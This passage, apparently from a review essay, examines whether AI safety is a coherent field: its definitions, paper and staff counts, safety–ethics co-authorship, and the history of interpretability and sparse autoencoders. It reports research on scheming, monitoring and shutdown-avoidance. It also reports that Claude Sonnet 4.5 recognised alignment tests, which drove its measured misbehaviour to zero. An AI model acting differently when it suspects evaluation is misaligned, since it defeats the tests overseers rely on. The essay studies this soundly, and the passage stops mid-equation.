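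The two philosophers argue that researchers often apply a narrower concept than the one they would endorse. One such concept limits the field mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. The AI Alignment Forum, for example, says it exists foremost because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. An influential 2021 paper on the safety of machine learning emphasises long-term and unlikely but extreme risks. Wikipedia's article on AI safety defines the field broadly, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future. Another narrow concept treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude proposals to license large AI models and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

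This evidence consists of selected quotations. Harding and Kirk-Giannini did not survey researchers or count how often each definition appears. Some of the quotations also fit the broad definition, because an organisation can focus on the harm it considers worst without denying that other harms belong to the field. The strongest evidence would be a record of what reviewers, funders and conference organisers reject as off-topic.

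Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the broad definition partly because it connects problems that have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. They also argue on practical grounds, comparing three imaginary research communities. Members of the first choose projects and advisers according to how much harm these are likely to prevent. Members of the second do the same but consider only catastrophic harms, and members of the third consider only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm.

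The conclusion follows easily if people can estimate how much harm each project would prevent, but the experts in Singapore could not agree on whether loss of control was plausible. When people disagree that much, a community with a narrower purpose may protect work that a general committee would reject, much as Lakatos wanted to protect young research programmes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophe would still receive priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it does not deserve priority over other work.

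In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) studied the field's boundary by reviewing published research. They searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which ended on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not present a clear need for safe AI, or applied only to a very specific use. That left 383 papers.

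Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risk each addressed. The largest of the eight groups concerned noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted images that cause a system to make mistakes. Other large groups concerned poor monitoring and systems whose designers had misunderstood the requirements. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included work on corrigibility and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. The most common type of research was developing and testing an algorithm. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older work on the safety of technology, and that people should stop treating existential risk as its defining concern.

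The review shows that there is a large literature on ordinary technical failures. It is weaker evidence about what the field consists of, because the result depends on the reviewers' search terms and sources. "Robust" has been a common word in statistics for decades, so the search was bound to find many papers on noisy data. It had no terms for bias or misinformation, so it was poorly suited to showing whether researchers consider them part of AI safety. It also left out most preprints and all posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which excluded much of the work on catastrophic risk. The reviewers acknowledge most of these limits. Some of the 383 papers may also be by people who don't consider their work AI safety.

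### How separate safety and ethics are

If safety and ethics researchers see themselves as working in different fields, they probably write few papers together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller looked for this pattern in 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only one set of terms, and as mixed if it matched both. Only 9.5 per cent were mixed.

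Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. They also found that 5 per cent of papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the connections between the two. They interpret this as a deep split, with the links across it depending on a few people. They relate the split to a long-running argument. Some ethics researchers think that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms, while some engineers think that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system.

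The labels make the split harder to measure than these figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller restricted the collaboration network to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these, 27 per cent were pure safety, 22 per cent were pure ethics, and 51 per cent were mixed, meaning they had published on both. That is hard to reconcile with more than four fifths of collaborations staying within one field.

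The published percentages suggest an explanation. Let SS be the number of links between two safety authors, EE the number between two ethics authors, and SE the number between one of each. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links were with other safety authors, and that the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. If there were no other kinds of link, then

SS/(SS + SE) = 0.735 and EE/(EE + SE) = 0.682,

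which makes SS about 2.77 times SE, and EE about 2.14 times SE. The share of all links that stay on one side is then

(SS + EE)/(SS + EE + SE) ≈ 4.92/5.92 ≈ 0.831.

This matches the published total. Links to a separate mixed group would have lowered the total, so the calculation must have either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each to one side. If it excluded them, the 83.1 per cent describes only the half of the authors who had never crossed over. If it assigned them to sides, many of the links within safety or ethics involve people who work on both.

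The method also builds in some similarity between collaborators, because authors get their labels from their papers and collaborators share at least one paper. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this does not remove the effect.

The bridging figure has a different problem. Although the abstract refers to papers, the figure comes from a table that counts authors. For each pair of a safety author and an ethics author, the researchers looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The 5 per cent of authors with the most connections appeared in 88.1 per cent of these chains. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the share was still 86.4 per cent. Well-connected people link most parts of this network, whatever the subject, so the concentration reveals very little about safety and ethics in particular.

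Another of their measurements is better evidence of a gap. Within five steps, a chain of co-authors connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels. But the share was slightly lower still, at 15 per cent, for pairs in which both authors worked on ethics, so part of the apparent gap may come from a loosely connected ethics community.

The choice of keywords also affects the results. The safety list includes "interpretability", "explainability", "human feedback" and even "testing". The ethics list includes "misinformation", "hate speech" and "transparency". A paper about explaining loan decisions to applicants could match the safety list, and would be classified as mixed if it also mentioned algorithmic fairness. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, misinformation would belong on the safety list. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that a different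 classification could give different results. Their data support the more modest conclusion that specialists in safety and in ethics tend to write with others in their own specialty, and that many other researchers publish on both.

### Who knows the vocabulary

Basic AI safety terms may mean little to other AI researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Of the 111 people who responded, about two thirds were academics and 9 per cent worked in AI safety.

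Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The abstract is wrong to say that only 21 per cent had heard of the term, because the 63 per cent whom Field counts as unfamiliar include people who had heard it but knew nothing more. More respondents knew about the alignment problem (47 per cent), and about as many knew about scalable oversight (23 per cent).

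Respondents could be unfamiliar with these terms and still accept the ideas. Just over half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the thesis of instrumental convergence. Unfamiliar terms are also normal in a science divided into specialties, and Kuhn would have expected each specialty to have words that its neighbours don't use. Around 40 per cent of the same people were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard but specialised tool in machine learning.

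Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that others overstated catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it. The response rate was about 10 per cent, so the sample may not represent AI researchers in general. It is even weaker evidence about agreement within AI safety. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them, and most had taken part in the same fellowship.

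### What "mechanistic" means

Specialists can also use the same word differently. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest is research that identifies the internal causes of a network's output. For example, given the sequence ABABA, a language model may predict B because some of its components, called induction heads, find an earlier A and copy what came after it. A looser technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals, whether or not it establishes causes. The other two meanings are social. The term can refer to work by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through concern about AI risk, or to all research on interpreting AI models.

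Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, introduced the term in 2020, when he was studying systems that classify images. Researchers usually explained such a system's answer by highlighting the pixels that had most influenced it, but many had begun to doubt these highlights. Olah wanted a separate name for working out what the network computes, as a programmer might reconstruct the source code of a finished program. The difference between the two approaches was clear in image research.

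The distinction became less clear when Olah's followers began studying language models. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, had been studying how such models work internally since at least 2016, and had already argued about many of the same difficulties. Many of the newcomers published on forums and blogs and did not know this work, while the older group often did not know the newcomers existed. When the two groups met, established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods.

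By then the groups were difficult to tell apart by technique. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, wrote in a 2022 guide that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and taste. He classified activation patching as mechanistic. In this technique, a researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Nanda credited it to a paper on editing the facts stored in language models, but classified that paper as non-mechanistic. Even the highlighting methods, which Olah had wanted to distinguish from his own, later returned as part of the mechanistic toolkit.

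Some researchers have tried to restore a precise meaning to the term by requiring a complete causal explanation, from the model's input to its output. This definition would exclude most of the early work that made the term popular, including the study of induction heads, which explains only one part of that path. Few people have adopted it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe think the term also spread for social and financial reasons. Students were excited about mechanistic interpretability, and charities had put millions of dollars into it, so researchers from the older community began to use the label for work they might previously have called something else. A reader who sees "mechanistic" in a title still has to check whether the paper tests a causal claim, and can no longer assume that it comes from the newer community.

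## Is AI safety dividing into working sub-fields?

A working sub-field has its own problems, methods and community. A long list of research areas doesn't prove that AI safety has divided into such sub-fields, because people who work under a label like "mechanistic interpretability" may share neither methods nor colleagues. Recent counts of papers and staff give some idea of which areas might qualify.

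### What the conferences publish

In 2026 a team counted the AI safety papers at three major machine learning conferences: NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning and the International Conference on Learning Representations. The team used an AI model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts, into four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, in the safety class, then assigned each one to one of 17 areas.

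The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3 per cent of accepted papers) to 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026 (8.3 per cent). The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS. About nine tenths of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so most of these areas have had very little time to develop their own traditions.

| Area | What researchers try to do | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explain how models work internally | 657 |
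| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise work that people cannot fully check | 164 |
| Eleven other areas | Includes agent foundations (27) and control (9) | 267 |

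Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities, research on scheming and deception, and monitoring grew from almost nothing. The spread of capable language models probably explains much of this, since older systems such as image classifiers didn't need to be tested for scheming.

The ranking depends on where the team drew the boundaries. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards all concern attacks on models and defences against them, and together they have 783 papers, more than interpretability. The AI model had no information about whether the people in these areas form one community or three. It also had to classify papers that explain a model's answers under safety or under reliability and explanation, a boundary the team considers inherently fuzzy.

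Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had earlier mapped the field differently. They linked terms that appeared together in the titles and abstracts of 383 papers and found four clusters. The largest concerned people and society, with terms such as trust and accountability. Another concerned the control of agents in uncertain surroundings, and a third included cybersecurity. The maps may differ partly because their papers were older and came from a different search, but well-established sub-fields should be easier to recognise from one map to the next.

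The conference count also leaves out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 707 alignment preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, while the three conferences had accepted only 114 safety papers by the end of 2022. The gap is large, although a forum post may contain much less work than a conference paper and the two counts use different definitions.

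It is also uneven. Control, the subject of Greenblatt's dispute with Wentworth, has only nine papers, so someone who followed only these conferences could easily miss it. The team therefore says its count measures how AI safety is entering mainstream AI research, not the field as a whole.

With a wider definition, the field looks far larger. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimated that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety appeared from 2018 to 2023. The conference count found 215 from 2019 to 2023. ETO searched a much larger literature and included almost anything commonly associated with safety or security. Yet it put safety at about 2 per cent of AI research, close to the conferences' 1.5 per cent for 2023. Both shares are small, but the two counts would lead to very different estimates of how many people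 work in the field.

### Who does the work

A full-text search of the papers in the conference count found links to listed safety organisations, training programmes or funders in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 retrievable papers from 2026, or 16 per cent. The search is estimated to have missed about a tenth of such links, which would raise the 2026 figure to between 17 and 18 per cent. Nine papers are too few to give a reliable baseline, but most of the recent growth comes from researchers without a known link to these organisations.

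This could mean that useful problems and techniques are spreading, as the T4 mutants did among phage laboratories, or that people have put a fashionable name on work they would have done anyway. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that 78 per cent of authors had written just one paper on safety or ethics at the conferences it covered, which suggests that many newcomers do not stay in the field. Many of these authors were presumably students or recent arrivals, so some will write more.

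The people who stay may still connect the groups. Google DeepMind's researchers led 42 of the safety papers in the conference count but contributed to 107. They often co-write papers with outside groups or advise those groups, and Crane found that a few well-connected people could hold a research area together.

Estimates of the field's full-time staff are much smaller than the number of authors. One researcher estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, with about 600 of the later total in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The researcher made both estimates by listing organisations and guessing how many full-time staff each had. In 2022 the researcher used staff pages, LinkedIn, publication records and conversations with employees, and added about 80 independent researchers and others. The 2022 list came to 363 people,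 with a plausible range of 140 to 761. For 2025 the researcher found organisations with an AI search tool and checked their websites.

Part of the increase comes from counting differently. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was counted as having 4 people in 2022 and 25 in 2025, but one of its employees said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 did relevant work. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, however, said that its technical staff had been undercounted, at 10 instead of about 18, and that the list omitted many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the name. The doubling of technical staff is therefore more believable than the fivefold increase in non-technical staff. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people at AI companies who focus on safety might fit on one transatlantic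 flight.

### Journals, conferences and textbooks

Besides the recognised jobs that Mullins looked for, a specialty usually has somewhere to publish and reviewers who understand its work.

For years the main specialist publication was a website, the Alignment Forum. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, the site opened in October 2018 and replaced a forum for agent foundations from about 2015. The Alignment Forum's founders wrote that they might have invested in a journal or conference two decades earlier, but that a website allowed faster and more thorough criticism.

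By 2026 some alignment researchers had decided that they needed a journal. In their plan for the Alignment Journal, they complained that most work posted on forums gets little expert review, that conferences favour short-term gains in performance, and that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the problems. They proposed paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and having one reviewer of each accepted paper write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. The journal began by inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open to everyone in October 2026.

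The Alignment Journal will serve only part of the field. Its editors want claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as theorems or precise conceptual arguments. They also welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in advanced systems. But they will reject without review interpretability papers that only report what researchers found in a model, along with new benchmarks and studies of attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. Many papers in the largest areas of the conference count probably fit those descriptions. The founders acknowledged in *An Alignment Journal* that "AI alignment" is a contested label, and one commenter thought "theoretical AI safety" would describe the journal better.

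Donors have paid for the journal's first year, so its existence shows that its founders and funders want a community of this kind. Better evidence will be whether researchers who could publish elsewhere submit good work, and whether the editors can find enough qualified reviewers.

Large conferences have also made room for alignment. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a special track on it in 2025 and 2026 and published each year's papers in a separate volume. For its February 2027 conference, AAAI made alignment one of three technical tracks, alongside the main track and AI for social impact. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has its own conference, with 58 items in its online proceedings. Their topics range from privacy in language models to how people's desire for robots relates to the time they spend on a task and their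 well-being.

These venues recognise alignment or safety as a subject but don't divide it into specialties. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) recommends that major venues separate the sub-areas of alignment in their submission tracks and choose reviewers accordingly. A reviewer who can judge a proof about agents may not be able to tell whether an interpretability experiment is sound.

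The field has at least one general textbook, Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). It covers subjects from safety engineering to governance, so it introduces newcomers to the whole field rather than training them in one specialty.

### Degrees and jobs

Universities have begun to offer degrees in AI safety, but they mean different things by the name. The University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) called its programme the only one in the UK devoted solely to the safety of AI. York researches how to assure the safety of autonomous systems throughout their working lives, which is close to the tradition Dobbe draws on. King's College London and Imperial College London run the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, where students use symbolic AI, in which explicit rules and models let people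 verify what a system will do (*PhD programme*). The University of Florida's *Education* page describes a two-year master's degree, still in development, that combines technical safety with ethics and governance.

Graduates of these programmes could all say they had studied AI safety but have few techniques in common. Courses closer to the conference papers tend to be shorter. For example, the five-day Oxford course in *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) is organised around alignment methods, interpretability, monitoring and social questions. The organisers of one *AI evaluation programme* hope it will lead to the first master's degree in evaluation and safety, and describe it as a first step towards a formal academic discipline.

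Most specialist training takes place in fellowships outside universities. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical fellowships in 2026, about twice the field's estimated total staff in 2025. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the other programmes matched that rate, at least 1,600 people would join the field in one year. It is more likely that many fellows attend several programmes or leave the field, or that the staff estimates miss many of the places where fellows work. Organisations also report a shortage of senior researchers to supervise the newcomers.

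An alignment student who wants a university career usually has to satisfy a department that exists for another subject, whereas Wundt's students could aim for a chair like his. The Alignment Journal's editors and advisers include professors of computer science, electrical engineering, neuroscience and mathematics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads an alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but his post is in electrical engineering and computer science. Daniel Murfet left a permanent post in mathematics at the University of Melbourne to lead research at Timaeus, an interpretability organisation. Jobs at companies and non-profits may make this dependence on other departments matter less than it did in nineteenth-century Germany.

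### Which areas qualify

Interpretability is the strongest candidate for a sub-field. It has recognisable problems, techniques such as activation patching, and organisations that do little else. The 2025 staff list includes about 120 interpretability researchers at ten organisations, if everyone listed at Anthropic is counted as one. That is close to the size Kuhn thought typical of a scientific community. The main doubt is whether the older and newer groups that study language models now form one community or two.

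Adversarial robustness also looks like a specialty, but it belongs to machine learning and computer security at least as much as to AI safety. Alignment training is harder to separate from ordinary product development because companies use many of the same methods to make a model helpful and to make it safe.

Researchers in agent foundations, by contrast, share distinctive questions and have had a forum since about 2015, but there are few of them. According to the 2025 list, the area has only eight active full-time staff, at three organisations, though the list leaves out some independent researchers, including Wentworth. Even so, the area resembles what Mullins called a network or a small cluster, and it has no regular supply of positions for students. Control may be at a similar stage.

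Anthropic's researchers used interpretability to check their automated audits, which is some evidence that these areas can use one another's results. The exchange resembles the one between breeders and microscopists, but it took place within one company.

### The network data that would settle it

Co-authorship would show whether the areas have separate communities. For *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), researchers measured how closely 150 AI topics were related through the people who worked on them. A similar calculation for AI safety could begin by listing how many papers each author had written in two areas. If author i has written aᵢ papers in one and bᵢ in the other, the relatedness of the areas is

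Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

Suppose one author has three papers on interpretability, another has three on control, and a third has two on each. The relatedness of the two areas is 4/13, or about 0.31. It would be 0 if the areas had no authors in common and 1 if every author divided their work between them in the same proportion. Researchers could shuffle the authors among the papers at random and recalculate the relatedness. If the areas are real communities, their relatedness should be well below the shuffled value, because specialists mostly stay in their own area.

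Citations would show whether the areas use one another's work. *Constructing the Field of Philanthropic and Nonprofit Studies* (2026) tests another young field this way. An algorithm first finds groups of papers that cite one another heavily, without being told what anyone calls them. The connection between two groups, A and B, is then

links between A and B / (links within A + links within B).

If interpretability papers had 600 links among themselves, control papers had 200, and 80 links crossed between the two areas, the result would be 80 divided by 800, or 0.1. A value near zero would suggest fragmentation. If the groups found by the algorithm did not match the named areas at all, the names would be little more than labels.

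Areas of AI safety can be compared with established parts of AI by their clustering coefficients, which measure how often two of a researcher's co-authors have also written together. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports coefficients of 0.377 for machine learning and 0.399 for natural language processing from 2020 to 2024, the lowest either field had reached, as researchers increasingly worked across teams. A much higher coefficient in an area of AI safety would suggest that its researchers form closed groups and seldom work with outsiders.

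Roytburg and Miller's data cannot answer these questions, because they divided authors only between safety and ethics. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* cites their study as evidence about citations, but they analysed co-authorship and deliberately left citations out. The team behind the conference count has proposed studying citations next, and adding preprints and forum posts. Without preprints and forum posts, agent foundations and control would barely appear in the data. Researchers would also need to follow people over several years to find out whether students trained in an area get jobs there and train students of their own.

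## Do findings in AI safety build on one another?

Citations can show that researchers read one another's work, but not that later work is better because of it. Stronger evidence would be a problem that one group left unsolved and another solved, or a measurement that researchers can compare with new ones years later. Interpretability, the area of AI safety most likely to be a working sub-field, has a record of groups taking up problems from earlier groups. Lasting measurements should come from tests of AI systems, and Leike's case that models are becoming better aligned depends on such tests.

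### An inheritance from neuroscience

Lee Sharkey thinks mechanistic interpretability has built on earlier work from the start. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a talk he published as a blog post in June 2025, he argued that the area inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience, which studies how brains process information, and connectionism, which tries to explain thought using networks of simple connected units.

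The inherited ideas include the notions that networks represent things at all, that a representation can be spread across many neurons, that the same neurons can hold several representations at once, and that networks build abstract representations out of simpler ones.

Interpretability researchers also work much as neuroscientists do. To find out what an artificial neuron does, they look for the inputs that activate it most, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with neurons in cats' brains in 1959. To find out whether part of a network matters, they switch it off, as neuroscientists do by cooling or burning part of an animal's brain. The two fields have made similar discoveries too. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron in a patient's brain that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported one in an artificial network that responded to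 Donald Trump.

Sharkey calls this inheritance unfortunate, because computational neuroscientists have not made a huge amount of progress with it. One of his readers cited a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor running old video games. Engineers already knew how the chip processed information, but the many patterns Jonas and Kording found did not explain it. Another reader, who had trained in neuroscience, thought some of Sharkey's parallels were superficial, since researchers in almost every science increase or decrease something to see what happens.

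### Two waves

Sharkey also describes smaller paradigms, which he calls "waves", within the inherited one. The first wave lasted from about 2012 to 2021 and mostly concerned systems that classify images. Many people in machine learning doubted that a network had any internal structure a person could understand, so finding some was a contribution in itself. By 2020 Olah and colleagues were describing "features" as the basic units of a network. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's ear.

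Interpretability researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for one feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neuroscientists had known about similar neurons in brains since perhaps 1998, and Sharkey finds it curious that the first wave of interpretability researchers had not borrowed this idea from neuroscience along with the others.

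The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent three features. It can give each feature its own pattern of activity across the two neurons:

(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2).

These are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The network measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adding the results. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a network that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so each looks half as strong as it is. The arrangement works well only when features rarely occur together. The arrangement also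 explains polysemantic neurons, since all three features affect the first neuron.

Sharkey dates the second wave from 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied such arrangements in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Researchers soon adopted a method for separating the features, sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₘ. It describes the first network's activity at a given moment, x, as a combination of a few of them:

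x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and the number f is its strength, which is zero for most latents most of the time. In the early versions, training minimised

(error in reconstructing x)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The second term is a penalty that keeps most of the strengths at zero, and λ sets its size. Many of the resulting latents each responded to a single recognisable thing, as researchers had hoped.

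The method also had faults, and some of them led to very orderly research. One was "shrinkage". Suppose x consists of a single direction of length 1 at strength a. The SAE then minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the best value of f is

f = a − λ/2,

which is always too low. Some researchers dealt with this by penalising the number of active latents instead of their strengths. But that penalty depends only on how often latents are active on average, so an SAE could satisfy it with a few latents that were active much of the time and many that hardly ever were. The frequently active ones often made no sense to people. A team at Google DeepMind then added a further penalty on high frequencies, which removed most of these latents at little cost in accuracy. In Kuhn's terms this was normal science, in which each solution raised a new puzzle that researchers could also solve.

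Other anomalies were more serious. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones. A latent for mathematics, for example, might be replaced by latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers cannot tell which dictionary has the network's real features. In feature absorption, a latent stays inactive, for no apparent reason, on some inputs that seem to fit it. A latent for words that begin with S, for instance, may stay inactive for the word "short". This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower when the SAE uses a single latent for both "short" and its initial S than when it uses two. The penalty therefore favours a description that is shorter but less natural, which led Sharkey to doubt that sparsity was the right goal.

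Researchers also lack an agreed definition of a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word can refer to: a neuron, a direction, an entry in an SAE's dictionary, or a part of a circuit (a group of connected parts that produces some behaviour). It attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about which level of a network to study. Sharkey suspects that many of the area's other conceptual problems come from this one.

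### A test of sparse autoencoders

Sharkey thought these problems had accumulated into a crisis by 2025, and that one result had been decisive. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), the Google DeepMind team that had worked on the frequency problem, wanted to know whether SAEs were useful. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an SAE's dictionary, so the team chose the practical task of detecting when someone was asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. People could score the results without referring to interpretability.

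The simplest way to do this is a linear probe. Researchers take the model's internal activity, x, for thousands of harmful and harmless prompts and find the weights, w, and the constant, b, for which the score

w · x + b

best separates the two groups. The team compared this with probes that could use only one SAE latent or a few. It expected the linear probe to do well on familiar prompts and the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar ones. A probe that can use every detail of x may rely on accidental differences between the two groups, whereas a few meaningful latents should capture what harmful requests have in common.

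The team used the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model. It trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 similar ones, and then tested them on 3,850 from other collections, including harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless ones that looked alarming. It measured how likely a probe was to give a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would give a probability of 0.5.

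The linear probe scored 1.0 on the first two sets and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes with a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also lost information. A linear probe that used the original SAEs' reconstruction of x scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one that used x itself, although the difference on the training prompts was only about 0.001.

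The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the team had used them to clean the data. Through a latent that responded to question marks, the team had discovered that only the harmless prompts included questions, a difference that a linear probe could have exploited. The team also became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have won, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. It concluded that SAEs were still worth having but that the field had probably invested too much in them, and it made basic research on them a lower priority.

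Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Simpler methods could even match the SAEs' success at spotting faults in data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a good alternative. This study and the earlier one are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But both teams had invested heavily in SAEs and had reason to hope for a different answer, which makes the results more credible.

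One of Sharkey's readers argued that the failure was unsurprising, because researchers in explainable AI had long discussed similar problems, and that the more important question was why the interpretability community had taken so long to notice. If this is right, the community built on its own findings but was slow to adopt findings from outside.

### Which parent field

The neuroscientific paradigm has a poor record partly because brains are hard to study. Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, thought the framework itself was also wrong. Artificial networks are easy to experiment on, and researchers had already spent several years studying them with the paradigm's ideas, so he took their limited progress as weak evidence against those ideas. Sharkey agreed that the framework might be wrong but thought a better one could be fairly similar to current ideas. He saw no reason to assume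 that slow progress meant researchers should look for something more different.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, asked what people should call an area with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter if they stopped using "pre-paradigmatic", as Sharkey wanted. Someone suggested "lacks good paradigms", but Benson-Tilsen wanted a single word because such areas have a lot in common, and people need to be able to discuss how to do research in them and how to build them up. These areas resemble the fields Masterman described, whose techniques work well but only in areas narrower than the subject people set out to understand.

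Sharkey had already conceded much of the point, writing that his verdict depends on treating interpretability as a branch of neuroscience. Someone who treats it as a branch of machine learning, he wrote, could "very validly" call it pre-paradigmatic, because interpretability researchers have had to fight for recognition within machine learning and are still establishing which facts, concepts and practices everyone accepts. When Shai asked what a typical researcher should do differently depending on whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic, Sharkey said he wasn't sure the question mattered much in practice.

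In his account, researchers proposed the superposition hypothesis to explain polysemantic neurons, then developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in response, and the faults of SAEs became the next set of problems. People can agree that each group took up a difficulty the previous one had identified, even if they disagree about whether this happened within a paradigm.

### Usefulness or understanding

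After the disappointing results with SAEs, interpretability researchers disagreed about how to measure progress. In December 2025, Nanda and others on the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, they would choose problems that mattered for AGI safety, find a measurable task in today's models as a stand-in for each, and try the simplest methods first.

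Their argument came from their own experience. For much of 2024 they had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activity with a given number of latents. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE was useful for anything. They felt they had learned far more from tasks like detecting harmful requests.

Their model of good research was some work at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal activity, v, associated with this recognition, and weakened it by replacing x with

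x − αv,

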